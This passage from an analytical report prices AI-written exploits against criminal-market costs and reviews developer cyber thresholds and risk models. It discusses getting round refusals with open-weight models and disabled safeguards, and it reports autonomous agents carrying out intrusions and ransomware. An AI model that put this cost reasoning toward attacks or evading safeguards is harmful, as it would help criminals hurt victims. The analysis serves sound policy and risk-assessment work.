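| Tokens | $15,700 | $15,700 |
| Building the harness | $15,000 | $0 |
| Checking the exploits | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $36,700 | $21,700 |
| Cost per exploit | $4,588 | $2,713 |

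Labour more than doubles the cost of the first batch, but the attacker can reuse the harness for the next. Both results are still far below the $33,000 that RAND's median of 22 days would cost at the same daily rate, although RAND studied older zero-day exploits for various software.

Access to the model may be the most important missing item. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so most attackers couldn't have bought its work at the published token price. Xiao and colleagues also turned off the safeguards on the public models they tested, and a customer who leaves them on may pay for an agent that refuses to start the work.

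In the Cybench results, refusals and blocks account for all seven of GPT-5.5's failures, all 106 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 39 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 40. Sol has the lowest cost per success in the table because a refused try costs almost nothing, but it would be a poor choice for an attacker who needed a particular puzzle solved. Refusals also depend on the harness. The same model refused the university test in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in ARTEMIS.

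DeepSeek v4 Flash refused nothing, and its maker can't cut off someone who runs it privately. An attacker blocked by the leading companies could use it instead, paying for computers rather than tokens. The cost of an exploit would then depend on whether an open-weight model can write it. Opus 4.8 succeeded in about three-quarters of its attempts at Cybench puzzles but produced none of the Windows escalations, so DeepSeek's similar success on the puzzles doesn't mean its users could get a Windows exploit for $2,000.

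## Which AI capabilities go beyond what is already for sale?

Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits that took full control of a Windows machine at a cost of about $2,000 each, and Crowdfense offers $100,000 for a Windows exploit that does the same. The two prices are for different goods, so the fiftyfold difference between them doesn't measure how much cheaper AI has made this ability. A lower price also lets an attacker do something new only if they couldn't afford the higher one.

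### A test for what is new

The following rule is an original formulation and doesn't come from the literature. Take an attacker with a budget *B* who wants a particular outcome. Let *M* be the cost of the cheapest route this attacker can buy, and *A* the cost of the route that uses an AI model. The model's capability is new for this attacker if

*A ≤ B < M*.

If the market price *M* is $100,000 and the cost of using the model *A* is $5,000, the capability is new for someone with $20,000. Someone with $200,000 could already buy the outcome, and someone with $1,000 still can't afford it. The capability is therefore new only for budgets between *A* and *M*, and for no one if *A* is higher than *M*.

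The cost of using AI and the cost of buying on the market are comparable only if they are for the same outcome, by the same deadline and with the same chance of success. If an agent rarely succeeds on any one attempt, an 80% chance of at least one success costs about 1.6 times the expected cost per success. An attacker whose expected cost is $2,000 per success would therefore need a budget of $3,200.

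A careless choice of outcome can decide the result in advance. A cheap exploit looks important if the outcome is "own a Windows exploit", but if the outcome is "read this company's email", a stolen password may already achieve it for less.

### When the outcome is already for sale

A model can still matter to an attacker who can afford the market price, most obviously because sellers turn some customers away. Computerworld reported in 2016 that zero-days seldom appear on criminal forums, and SecurityWeek wrote that sales usually involve "people who know people". Suppose a gang has $150,000 and wants an exploit that brokers sell for $100,000, but no broker will deal with the gang. Forum sellers ask $50,000, but only one listing in four is genuine and the gang can't test before paying, so a working exploit costs it $200,000 on average. A model that produced one for $40,000 would give the gang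 an exploit it couldn't count on buying. A government with the same budget, which brokers would sell to, would only save $60,000.

AI companies also turn customers away, but nobody can stop a criminal from using an open-weight model once it has been released. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Refusals hardly affected the results. A gang that Anthropic or OpenAI rejects may therefore only have to wait for a comparable open model. However, AISI warns that open models may not match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same schedule.

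A model can also make it worthwhile to attack many small targets. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, measure an attack's value as

*value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit*.

Suppose an accounting program has so few users that an attacker could reach only 200 of them and make $50 from each, for a total of $10,000. A specialist who needs 22 days at $1,500 a day to develop the exploit would cost $33,000, so the attack would lose $23,000. If a model supplied the exploit for $2,000, the attack would make $8,000, and the attacker could repeat it against dozens of other obscure programs. The attacker could already hire a specialist, but had no reason to pay for the work. Some obscure software was already worth attacking, though. KELA's *WordPress Exploits on Cybercrime Forums* (2026) describes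 an auction for a zero-day in a website plug-in with about 3,800 installations, with an immediate-sale price of $1,500.

The same reasoning applies after a break-in. In the 2025 paper, Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from 150 Enron employees. A model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as an ordinary scanning tool, for $60 to $100. At ten seconds per email, a person would need about 35 working weeks to read them all, which would cost $8,000 even at i-Soon's wage. An attacker with $500 could now search every employee's email instead of just one executive's.

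Speed matters most between the release of a patch and its installation. According to SecurityWeek, Mythos Preview produced all eight Windows exploits within 18 hours, while Microsoft's automatic service typically forces a restart only on day 11. If a company's 10,000 computers restart at an even rate over those 11 days, an exploit that is ready after 18 hours can reach about 9,300 of them, while one that arrives on day 10 can reach about 900. A buyer who waits for a seller therefore gets much less for the money.

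The gap can be even longer for open-source software. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have produced its first Firefox exploit within an hour of Mozilla publishing the fix in its source code, 18 days before users could install the new version. An attacker would still have needed a way out of the browser's isolation.

But attackers were often fast without such help. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the security company VulnCheck, which found evidence that 884 flaws were exploited for the first time in 2025. Attackers exploited almost 29% of these on or before the day the flaw was publicly recorded. A model that works from patches would have added little to most of those early attacks.

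Finally, an attacker who buys less has fewer accomplices who might talk or cheat. KELA describes a seller who asked $100 for an exploit and planned to sell only three copies to keep it scarce. Another forum user then posted a link to a free public version, and the seller accused the first buyer of leaking it. If each outsider has a 5% chance of betraying an attack, it stays secret 77% of the time with five outsiders and 90% of the time with two. For an affiliate hoping to keep $260,000 of a ransom, the difference is worth about $33,000. An AI company that keeps records of its customers' requests is an outsider too, so a cautious attacker has another reason to prefer an open-weight model.

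### Comparing Windows exploits like for like

Crowdfense's $100,000 is for an exclusive zero-day, which works on fully updated machines. Mythos Preview's eight exploits were N-days, so they should be compared with what an attacker would pay for an N-day that gives the same control over Windows.

KELA found an exploit available for free on a criminal forum, where its author had posted the source code to advertise a service writing exploits to order. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 1‑day exploit for Windows (CVE‑2026‑40369)* (2026) describes another on sale for $10,000, which the seller called more reliable than the free public demonstration. VPNCentral's *Alleged exploit sale for patched Windows RDS flaw raises fresh concern* reports a much higher price, which nobody has verified, for an exploit of a flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

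Zero-days sell in a separate price range. The listings in Positive Technologies' *Sale of a Windows 0day exploit* (2026) and *Sale of a 0-day vulnerability in Windows 11* (2026) are close to Crowdfense's offer, as was a listing from a decade earlier that Krebs on Security (2016) reported at $90,000. Some zero-days are free. Krebs on Security's *A Record Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026) describes a researcher, known as Nightmare Eclipse, who has been publishing exploits for Windows flaws, apparently including a privilege escalation that Microsoft hadn't yet patched.

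| Windows privilege escalation | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|
| N-day, source code on a forum | late 2025 | free |
| N-day, sold as more reliable than the public version | June 2026 | $10,000 |
| N-day in Remote Desktop, unverified | 2026 | $220,000 |
| Zero-day from Nightmare Eclipse | 2026 | free |
| Zero-day, one of several copies | late 2025 | $50,000 |
| Zero-day, only for physical machines with Intel processors | May 2026 | $100,000 |
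| Zero-day, said to work on fully patched systems | March 2026 | $160,000 |

Apart from the free releases, these are asking prices. The closest match is the $10,000 listing, which cuts the saving from fiftyfold to fivefold, before counting labour. At the rates assumed earlier, an attacker has to spend $15,000 on a harness, then about $2,700 per exploit on tokens and checking. One exploit therefore costs about $17,700, compared with $10,000 at the listed price, and two cost about $20,400, compared with $20,000. The model becomes cheaper only from the third exploit.

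Both assumptions could easily be wrong in ways that favour the model. Anthropic used a deliberately simple harness, and someone who could build it in a day would spend only $4,200 on the first exploit. The seller's listing might be fake, and if half of such listings are, buyers would spend an average of $20,000 to get a genuine exploit.

An attacker who has $5,000, does all the labour personally and has access to Mythos Preview can't afford the $10,000 exploit but can afford the model's, which costs about $2,000. The capability still isn't new if the target machine has missed the updates since November 2025, because the free exploit would work on it. It is new if the target is missing only this week's patch and nobody has published or sold an exploit yet. Most attackers couldn't get this capability in June 2026, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and none of the public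 models in its test wrote a Windows escalation.

The price gap between N-days and zero-days also looks smaller per day of use. On computers that restart within 11 days of a patch, a $2,000 N-day exploit works for about ten days, which comes to $200 a day. A $100,000 zero-day that lasted 1.4 years, RAND's average for exploits bought from outsiders, would cost $196 a day. However, the zero-day's owner can attack at any time in those 1.4 years instead of having to attack soon after each patch, as an N-day user must.

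A little evidence suggests that zero-days for sale on forums stay secret for months. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that the Russian security company BI.ZONE looked at listings from January to October 2026. It could check 70% of them, and 77% of those had no matching public description by November. Some of these flaws may be secret, but a listing for an exploit that doesn't exist would also have no match.

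### Did defences depend on scarce attackers?

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most defences rely on *attacker scarcity*. Sophisticated attacks need rare experts, who can handle only so many targets. A software company with 50 employees is safe from them, even if its defences are poor, because they spend their time on more valuable targets. According to Irregular, models can change this without running whole attacks, by speeding up the steps where attackers usually have to wait for an expert. Irregular's evidence includes a test in which an agent must analyse an unusual digital signature scheme and forge signatures. Until recently, models couldn't do this kind of task.

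How much this expands attacks depends on the share of the work that the model speeds up. If it makes a share *f* of the labour *k* times faster, the same people can carry out

*1 / (1 − f + f/k)*

times as many attacks. Suppose writing an exploit takes 22 working days and the rest of an operation takes 24 weeks, as in the cheaper spying operation priced earlier. The exploit is then about 15% of the labour, and making it ten times faster allows only 16% more operations. If models also speed up the searching and probing, so that *f* is 80%, the number of operations rises to 3.6 times. Irregular's argument is therefore much stronger for models that can help throughout an attack than for models that only write exploits.

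Irregular adds that attackers have the advantage because they can choose the weakest point, while defenders have to protect everything. Pesoli and colleagues emphasise that defenders have the full build system, the tests and the authority to ship a fix, which attackers lack. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview had identified 271 bugs for one Firefox release. Every fix removes a flaw that an attacker could have used as a zero-day, but it also gives attackers a patch to study, so organisations that install updates slowly may be worse off.

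Xiao and colleagues claim that cheap exploits dramatically expand the pool of people who can attack with N-days. At the prices above, people with a few thousand dollars who need an unpublished exploit gain the most. There is less evidence that a lack of exploits was holding people back. According to Pesoli and colleagues, VulnCheck tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 flaws from 2025, but could confirm that attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws. Many of those exploits may be poor, and AI-generated ones that don't work have made the count less reliable. Still, far more flaws had exploits than were confirmed to have been attacked, so most would-be attackers probably lacked something else.

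Recent figures give Anthropic some support. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's count of exploited flaws rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a two-thirds increase in the monthly rate. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, so N-days must have risen from roughly 3 to 7. Google's researchers think AI tools may be helping attackers turn patches into exploits, but they haven't shown that this caused the rise. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, because software makers and researchers disclosed twice as many in August as in January. Attackers exploited only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

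### Why a cheap bug isn't a cheap exploit

Pesoli and colleagues object to treating everything a model finds as the same product, so they sort its findings into classes. The cost rises at each step from a suspicion to a working attack. In an earlier search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 as high severity.

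To find the cost of an exploitable flaw, Pesoli and colleagues add the cost of generating the reports (*G*), validating them (*V*) and establishing their impact (*I*), then divide by the number that survive:

*cost per exploitable flaw = (G + V + I) / (N × s × e)*,

where *N* is the number of reports, *s* the share that turn out to be real and *e* the share of those that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic didn't publish the search's cost, so the table assumes $10,000 for the model, an hour to validate each report at $175 an hour, a day to assess each accepted flaw and one exploitable flaw in five.

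| Output | What it is | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate report | a suspicion that a flaw exists | $89 |
| Accepted vulnerability | a flaw the software's maker has confirmed | $1,345 |
| Exploitable vulnerability | a flaw with a believable route to an attack | $13,700 |
| Exploit chain | flaws and techniques that together give access to a defended target | not included |

Each exploitable flaw costs about 150 times as much as a report, and that doesn't include an exploit. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two crude browser exploits. They worked only with some of Firefox's security features removed, so Pesoli and colleagues warn against concluding that a production exploit costs $2,000.

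The defenders' list also includes a *remediation package*, which contains the tests, patch and explanation a maintainer needs. An attacker doesn't need this package but has to pay for reliability and stealth.

Under Pesoli and colleagues' price function, introduced earlier, the price of an exploit chain needn't fall to the cost of running a model, because buyers will still pay extra for an exploit that works reliably when they need it and that nobody else owns. They therefore expect cheap reports and expensive exploit chains to exist side by side.

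Prices on criminal forums fit this so far. CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) reports that BI.ZONE found them steady in 2026, with exploits for known flaws in web applications at $500 to $10,000 and zero-days for corporate equipment starting at $50,000. BI.ZONE's explanation is that criminals still have to buy from specialists because the AI tools it knows of can't yet write a complete working exploit. But if that is the reason, prices could fall once criminals get better tools.

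The weak point in the argument is that an attacker who makes an exploit doesn't pay the market price for it. An exploit chain might still sell for $1.5 million because its buyers want exclusivity and support, but a gang that can make a less polished one for $50,000 has a capability it couldn't afford before. Many gangs could also manage without long-term stealth. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, explains that criminals mostly use zero-days in fast mass attacks, since extortion makes it harder to keep using one for long.

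Pesoli and colleagues' evidence also dates from May 2026 or earlier. Their distinction between a flaw and a usable exploit chain still holds, but models have since got further towards turning flaws into usable chains.

### Phishing text

Writing a convincing email to one person isn't a new capability. Someone who earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week could research the victim and write the email in an hour, for $25, and many attackers can write it themselves.

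An attacker with $10,000 could newly afford 20,000 emails, each written for its recipient, if a model researched and wrote them for ten cents each. They would cost $2,000, compared with $500,000 by hand. Carlini and colleagues write that attackers previously had to choose between sending crude letters to millions of people and careful ones to a few. But better text doesn't supply the login code that Google demanded in most of the account-hacking cases described earlier, so the number of break-ins would grow by less than the number of good emails.

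### N-day exploits

Buying an exploit for a single known flaw often costs no more than using a model to write one. A model adds more when the attacker wants an exploit for every new patch on the day the patch is released, a service nobody seems to sell at a low price.

At least one attacker has built something like this. Geekweek's *AI atakuje i wykrada dane bez udziału ludzi* describes a Google report on a server running a tool called exploit_agent, probably set up by a Russian speaker. The tool continuously compared old and new versions of popular web applications, wrote exploits for the flaws it found and launched them without human help. The server held stolen data, and the operator seemed especially interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The operator had left the server unprotected, which is apparently how Google learned this.

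The report doesn't show that the tool could write a Windows exploit. Web applications are generally easier to exploit, and the prices BI.ZONE lists for those exploits start at $500. The tool was new in its speed and scale, but it is less clear that any single one of its exploits was beyond what a criminal could buy.

### Zero-days in hardened software

The test is most likely to find something new among exploit chains, because their prices are highest and brokers accept the fewest customers for them. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that joined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. Security Affairs' *OpenAI Astra Brings Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation to AI* reports that, in tests by experts, OpenAI's model Astra built one chain that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a malicious web file, and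 another that went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

Neither account gives the cost of these chains. Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a chain against desktop Chrome, so an attacker with $100,000 can't buy one. If each attempt by a model cost $100, that attacker could make 1,000 attempts. The model would then pass the test, with an 80% chance of producing a chain, even if only 0.16% of its attempts succeeded. This assumes that the attacker could recognise a success and had unrestricted access to the model.

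The one criminal case involves a much more modest exploit than a chain against a current browser or phone. Help Net Security reports that Google believes a criminal group used AI to develop a zero-day against a popular web-based administration tool. The exploit skipped the second login check but needed a valid username and password. Google alerted the tool's maker before the planned mass attack.

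### Autonomous end-to-end intrusion

Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and several people have estimated what each attempt cost. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) traces an early estimate of $12,500 to a calculation that charged all 100 million tokens at the price for text the model writes. That is too high, because an agent mostly rereads old text, which costs less. *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) estimates about $880 by scaling up the cost of a run by an older model, Opus 4.6. AISI later reported that a full 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much, which suggests about $425 per attempt if it used the same mix of token types.

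| Estimated cost per attempt | Cost per takeover at three in ten |
|---|---|
| $425 | $1,417 |
| $880 | $2,933 |
| $12,500 | $41,667 |

The same 20 hours of human work would cost $3,750 from a legal tester, or $500 from hired hackers at $1,000 a week. On cost alone, the model offers nothing new to anyone who could hire either of them. But LockBit's newcomers lacked this skill, and strangers find it the hardest to buy, so access matters more than price. By 23 July, according to Crosley, four publicly released closed models and one open-weight model had finished the test. The test starts with the attacker already inside an undefended network, so these results don't show that a beginner could take over a defended company.

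Attacks on real victims have been clumsier. The security company Sysdig reported what it calls the first ransomware attack run by an agent from start to finish, and named the attacker JadePuffer. According to TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, the agent got in through a known flaw, collected passwords, encrypted a database and left a ransom note. It once fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. But it didn't save the decryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the files by paying, and the note's payment address is a common example in Bitcoin documentation. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* adds that a person had set up the servers, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim.

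A LockBit affiliate with a working kit would have done better as a business than the agent did. The agent's advantage is that it can try old flaws on a huge number of neglected systems at almost no cost, and Sysdig expects this to expose more of those systems to attack.

Experienced gangs may gain more by combining people and agents. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) describes a ransomware attack in which a human operator and an agent split the work. If an agent does half of an operator's work, the same person can attack twice as many victims, and the gang doesn't need to find another operator it can trust.

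## How do AI developers and risk analysts use attacker budgets?

AI developers have rules for deciding when a model's hacking ability calls for stronger safeguards, but these rules hardly mention the attacker's budget. Risk analysts consider money more. They estimate what attacks cost, group attackers by budget and express the damage in dollars, but they seldom ask what else the same budget would buy.

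### Thresholds without a price

Most large developers have published a framework with *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise further tests or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, gives its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026 in its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

| Developer and level | What the model can do | Attacker named | Compared with |
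|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or find and exploit useful flaws | none | "existing bottlenecks" |
| OpenAI, Critical | develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | none | nothing |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | none | harm expected without it |
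| Anthropic | greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | none | nothing |
| Amazon | help find new, valuable flaws and automate their exploitation | moderately skilled, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge | public research and tools |
| Microsoft, High | help with highly disruptive attacks | low to medium skill | nothing |
| Microsoft, Critical | help find and exploit major flaws, or help experts attack hardened targets | low-skilled, or expert and well-resourced | nothing |

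None of these thresholds specifies a sum of money or what attackers can already buy. Microsoft's term "well-resourced" is the closest to a budget. Amazon comes closest to a market comparison by referring to "publicly available" tools, though these may not include tools sold on criminal forums. Meta instead describes the target, and one of its thresholds is the automated takeover of a fully patched company network that requires a second login check.

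The Anthropic row may be out of date, because Anthropic's 2026 safety policy doesn't include cyber risk (Halstead and Righetti, 2026, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*).

When AI developers and lawmakers use dollar figures, they use them to measure damage rather than attackers' budgets. According to Halstead and Righetti, OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in economic damage, while California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion. They estimate that NotPetya, a 2017 Russian attack that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, cost about $10 billion. A similar attack today would therefore cause about ten times the damage needed to meet California's threshold, but only a tenth of OpenAI's figure.

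The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words like "significant" leave each developer to decide how much help is too much, and that the frameworks mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally contain little about skilled, well-funded ones. Developers can measure a model's help in a controlled trial, where some people work with the model and others use existing resources such as a search engine. But an attacker with $10,000 could buy more help than a search engine provides, so a fairer trial might give both groups the same sum to spend on lawful tools and advice.

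Defining a threshold with a budget would also let outsiders check whether a model had crossed it. Suppose a developer promised stronger safeguards once a model could give an attacker with $20,000 and three months a Windows exploit that the attacker couldn't already buy. Mythos Preview's exploits for newly patched Windows flaws cost about $2,000 each, which the attacker could afford, so whether the model had crossed the threshold would depend on the market price. It would have if the unverified $220,000 listing is typical, but not if the $10,000 listing described earlier is, because the attacker could already buy an exploit at that price.

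A cautious developer could use the highest credible price. More capabilities would then count as new, and the developer would sometimes restrict a model for doing something criminals could already pay for. If a developer used the lowest price instead, fewer capabilities would count as new, and a single fake listing might lead it to declare a dangerous model safe.

### Which part of an attack costs the most?

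Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have tried to measure AI's effect on attackers' costs directly. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of the attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or require great skill. They propose tracking the cost of a "basket of cyber goods", much as statisticians track the prices of a basket of groceries to measure inflation.

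To fill the basket, they studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other attacks. They chose seven kinds of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They then divided attacks into seven phases, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's goal.

The next step was to find the expensive phases. Ten security experts at Google estimated the days of labour and direct expenses, such as hardware, needed to repeat each phase of 13 famous attacks. They assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the labour into dollars at $500,000 a year, and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

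| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the exploit or malware | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Studying the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Carrying out the final goal | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Using the exploit | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivering it to the victim | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Controlling the infected machines | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
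| Installing the malware | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The $525,000 comes almost entirely from one attack, the 2020 break-in at the software company SolarWinds. Without it, the average for that phase is $16,500. The shares are more useful than the dollar amounts for choosing what to test, because a single very large attack distorts them less.

The assumed salary affects the costs much more than each phase's share of them. Halving the salary halves the labour cost of every phase, so the ranking of the phases hardly changes unless direct expenses are large. At Google's rate, $206,700 pays for only about five months of one person's time. At i-Soon's wage of $1,000 a month, the same five months would cost about $5,000, though i-Soon's hackers might have needed much longer.

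Rodriguez and colleagues then chose 50 hacking challenges that tested skills needed in the bottlenecks. The challenges came from the security company Pattern Labs, which had never published them, so a model couldn't have learned the answers in training. The team let an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash run up to 30 commands per challenge.

| Difficulty | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
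| Very easy, to check that the model follows instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |

Gemini did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting flaws, with about 6%. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of a plan that wasn't working. The team concluded that Gemini couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities. Later models have written working Windows exploits, so that result is now mainly of historical interest, but the method can be applied to other models.

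The team wanted to score each model on how much it reduces an attacker's costs, but solving 11 of 50 challenges doesn't show how many dollars an attacker would save. Calculating that would require the model's cost per success on each challenge and the cost of a person doing the same work.

Comparing those figures with an attacker's budget would show when the savings make an attack affordable. Suppose an attack costs $200,000, and preparing the exploit accounts for 36% of that, or $72,000. A model that did this phase for free would reduce the total to $128,000. An attacker with $150,000 could then afford the attack, but one with $100,000 still couldn't. A model that made only the installation phase free would save $6,400, and almost no additional attackers could afford the attack as a result.

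### From a benchmark score to dollars of damage

Even an attack that many people can afford may do little harm if it usually fails. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report led by the research organisation SaferAI, tries to calculate the damage. It uses nine scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The attackers are based on RAND's five levels and range from amateurs who send phishing emails to leading states that spy on governments. In one scenario, a criminal syndicate at RAND's third level extorts small companies with ransomware.

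For each scenario, the expected damage in a year is

*number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*.

The chance of success comes from the steps of the attack, such as getting in, gaining more control and encrypting the files. SaferAI assumes that every step it includes has to work. If *s₁* to *sₙ* are the steps, then

*P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)*,

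where each term is the chance that a step works if the one before it did.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an attack has four steps with success chances of 50%, 60%, 50% and 40%, which gives an overall chance of 6%. An AI model raises the chance of getting in from 50% to 75%, which raises the overall chance to 9%. It also saves each gang enough time to attack more often, and a few new gangs start attacking.

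| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 6% | 9% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $60 million | $162 million |

No factor rose by more than half, but the expected damage nearly tripled because the increases multiply. Errors multiply in the same way.

SaferAI estimated the baselines in the "without AI" column from police and government data, security companies' reports and past attacks, and an expert reviewed each one. Most of the data come from before criminals made much use of AI. They already reflect the criminal market, because many of the attackers had bought access or rented ransomware. But nobody can tell from the total how much of the damage depended on what the attackers bought.

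To estimate the "with AI" column, SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench, the set of competition puzzles described earlier, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from bug bounty programmes. Experts looked at a benchmark task and imagined attackers with a model that could solve it and everything easier. They estimated each factor in the table for those attackers, along with a lowest and highest plausible value, then discussed one another's answers and estimated again. A computer drew thousands of random values from these ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage.

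Gathering estimates from experts took a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to supply 50 estimates per round for the small-company ransomware scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, although neither benchmark tests whether a model can write a persuasive email. Expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. SaferAI thinks this was partly because the simulated experts believed unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded some of the worst outcomes and lowered the average.

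SaferAI could compare the human and simulated experts in the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied together, so the humans' estimate of the increase in damage was in some places more than ten times as high. The humans' average was also above the range containing the middle half of the outcomes, which means that a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of it. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which seems right given how wide the ranges are.

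Money therefore enters SaferAI's calculation through the damage and through RAND's levels, which come with budgets, but none of the four factors is a price. If stolen access became cheaper, the experts would themselves have to notice and raise their estimate of the number of attempts.

An explicit budget could supply that number. In the earlier ransomware example, an attacker with $10,000 spent $787 on a joining fee and basic malware, then $100 on servers for each attempt. If access costs $500 per attempt, the remaining $9,213 covers 15 attempts, but at $2,700 it covers only three. The price of access alone would therefore change the expected damage from this attacker fivefold, even before estimating the effect of AI.

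That error would cancel out of a comparison between attacks with and without AI if the attacker had to buy access in both cases, but not if the model replaced the purchase. If a model could find a way into a network for $100, the same money would cover 46 attempts. That would be three times as many as before if access had cost $500, but 15 times as many if it had cost $2,700. The attacker would also need time for 46 attempts, so the budget has to be set in weeks as well as dollars.

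### What would it take to build a worm?

Halstead and Righetti, of the AI policy organisation GovAI, use attackers' budgets most directly. They studied *worms*, malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves, and considered only those that destroy or encrypt data. The best-known examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, which used exploits that the NSA had developed and an unknown group had stolen and leaked.

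Halstead and Righetti think the hardest part of making such a worm is the *elite exploit*, their term for a zero-click exploit that runs the attacker's code with at least an administrator's control and works on more than ten million systems. They based their cost estimate on EternalBlue, the stolen exploit used in both worms. It reportedly took NSA analysts nearly a year to develop, but the number of analysts isn't public. At a salary of $130,000 plus 40% for overheads, one analyst would have cost $182,000, three $546,000 and five $910,000.

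They then judged who could develop an elite exploit within a year, partly by comparing that cost with RAND's budgets. They also asked a panel of four cyber experts and 13 skilled forecasters.

| Attacker | Budget for one operation | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Professional working alone | $10,000 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
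| Team of ten | $1 million | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| Team of 100 with a state's help | $10 million | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| Leading state | $1 billion | 95% | 94% | 95% |

The budget is good evidence against the first two, who couldn't afford even a tenth of the lowest cost estimate. It is much less informative about the team of ten, which Halstead and Righetti think probably has enough money. They still give the team only a 6% chance because other evidence suggests that few groups have the skill.

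Even the claim that the team has enough money depends on the salary assumed. At the $500,000 a year that Rodriguez and colleagues used, three people would cost $1.5 million, more than the team's whole budget. The team could afford the same year of work at the NSA's salary, but not at Google's unless RAND's budget leaves out wages.

Halstead and Righetti also treat an exploit's market price as the most it could have cost to develop. They reason that a seller is unlikely to sell the same exploit twice, since the first customer to use it may expose it. But a seller who doesn't grant exclusive rights, like Hacking Team's main supplier, can recover the cost from several customers, so the price one customer pays could be lower than the development cost.

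To assess the effect of AI, the panel considered a scenario in which a study finds that a model lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Unlike the developers' thresholds, this scenario specifies an attacker, a time limit and a success rate. The hackers correspond to the $10,000 row of the table, although RAND allows them only several weeks for an operation.

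Checking it with forty hackers working for 13 weeks, at the legal testing rate of $7,500 a week each, would cost $3.9 million. If ten of them succeeded, the true success rate could still be anywhere from about 14% to 40%.

The scenario doesn't say how much the hackers can spend on the model. If an elite exploit took $50,000 in tokens, hackers with $10,000 might succeed in a study that covered their token costs but not on their own. Stating a spending limit would remove this ambiguity and let testers stop a run when it reached the limit.

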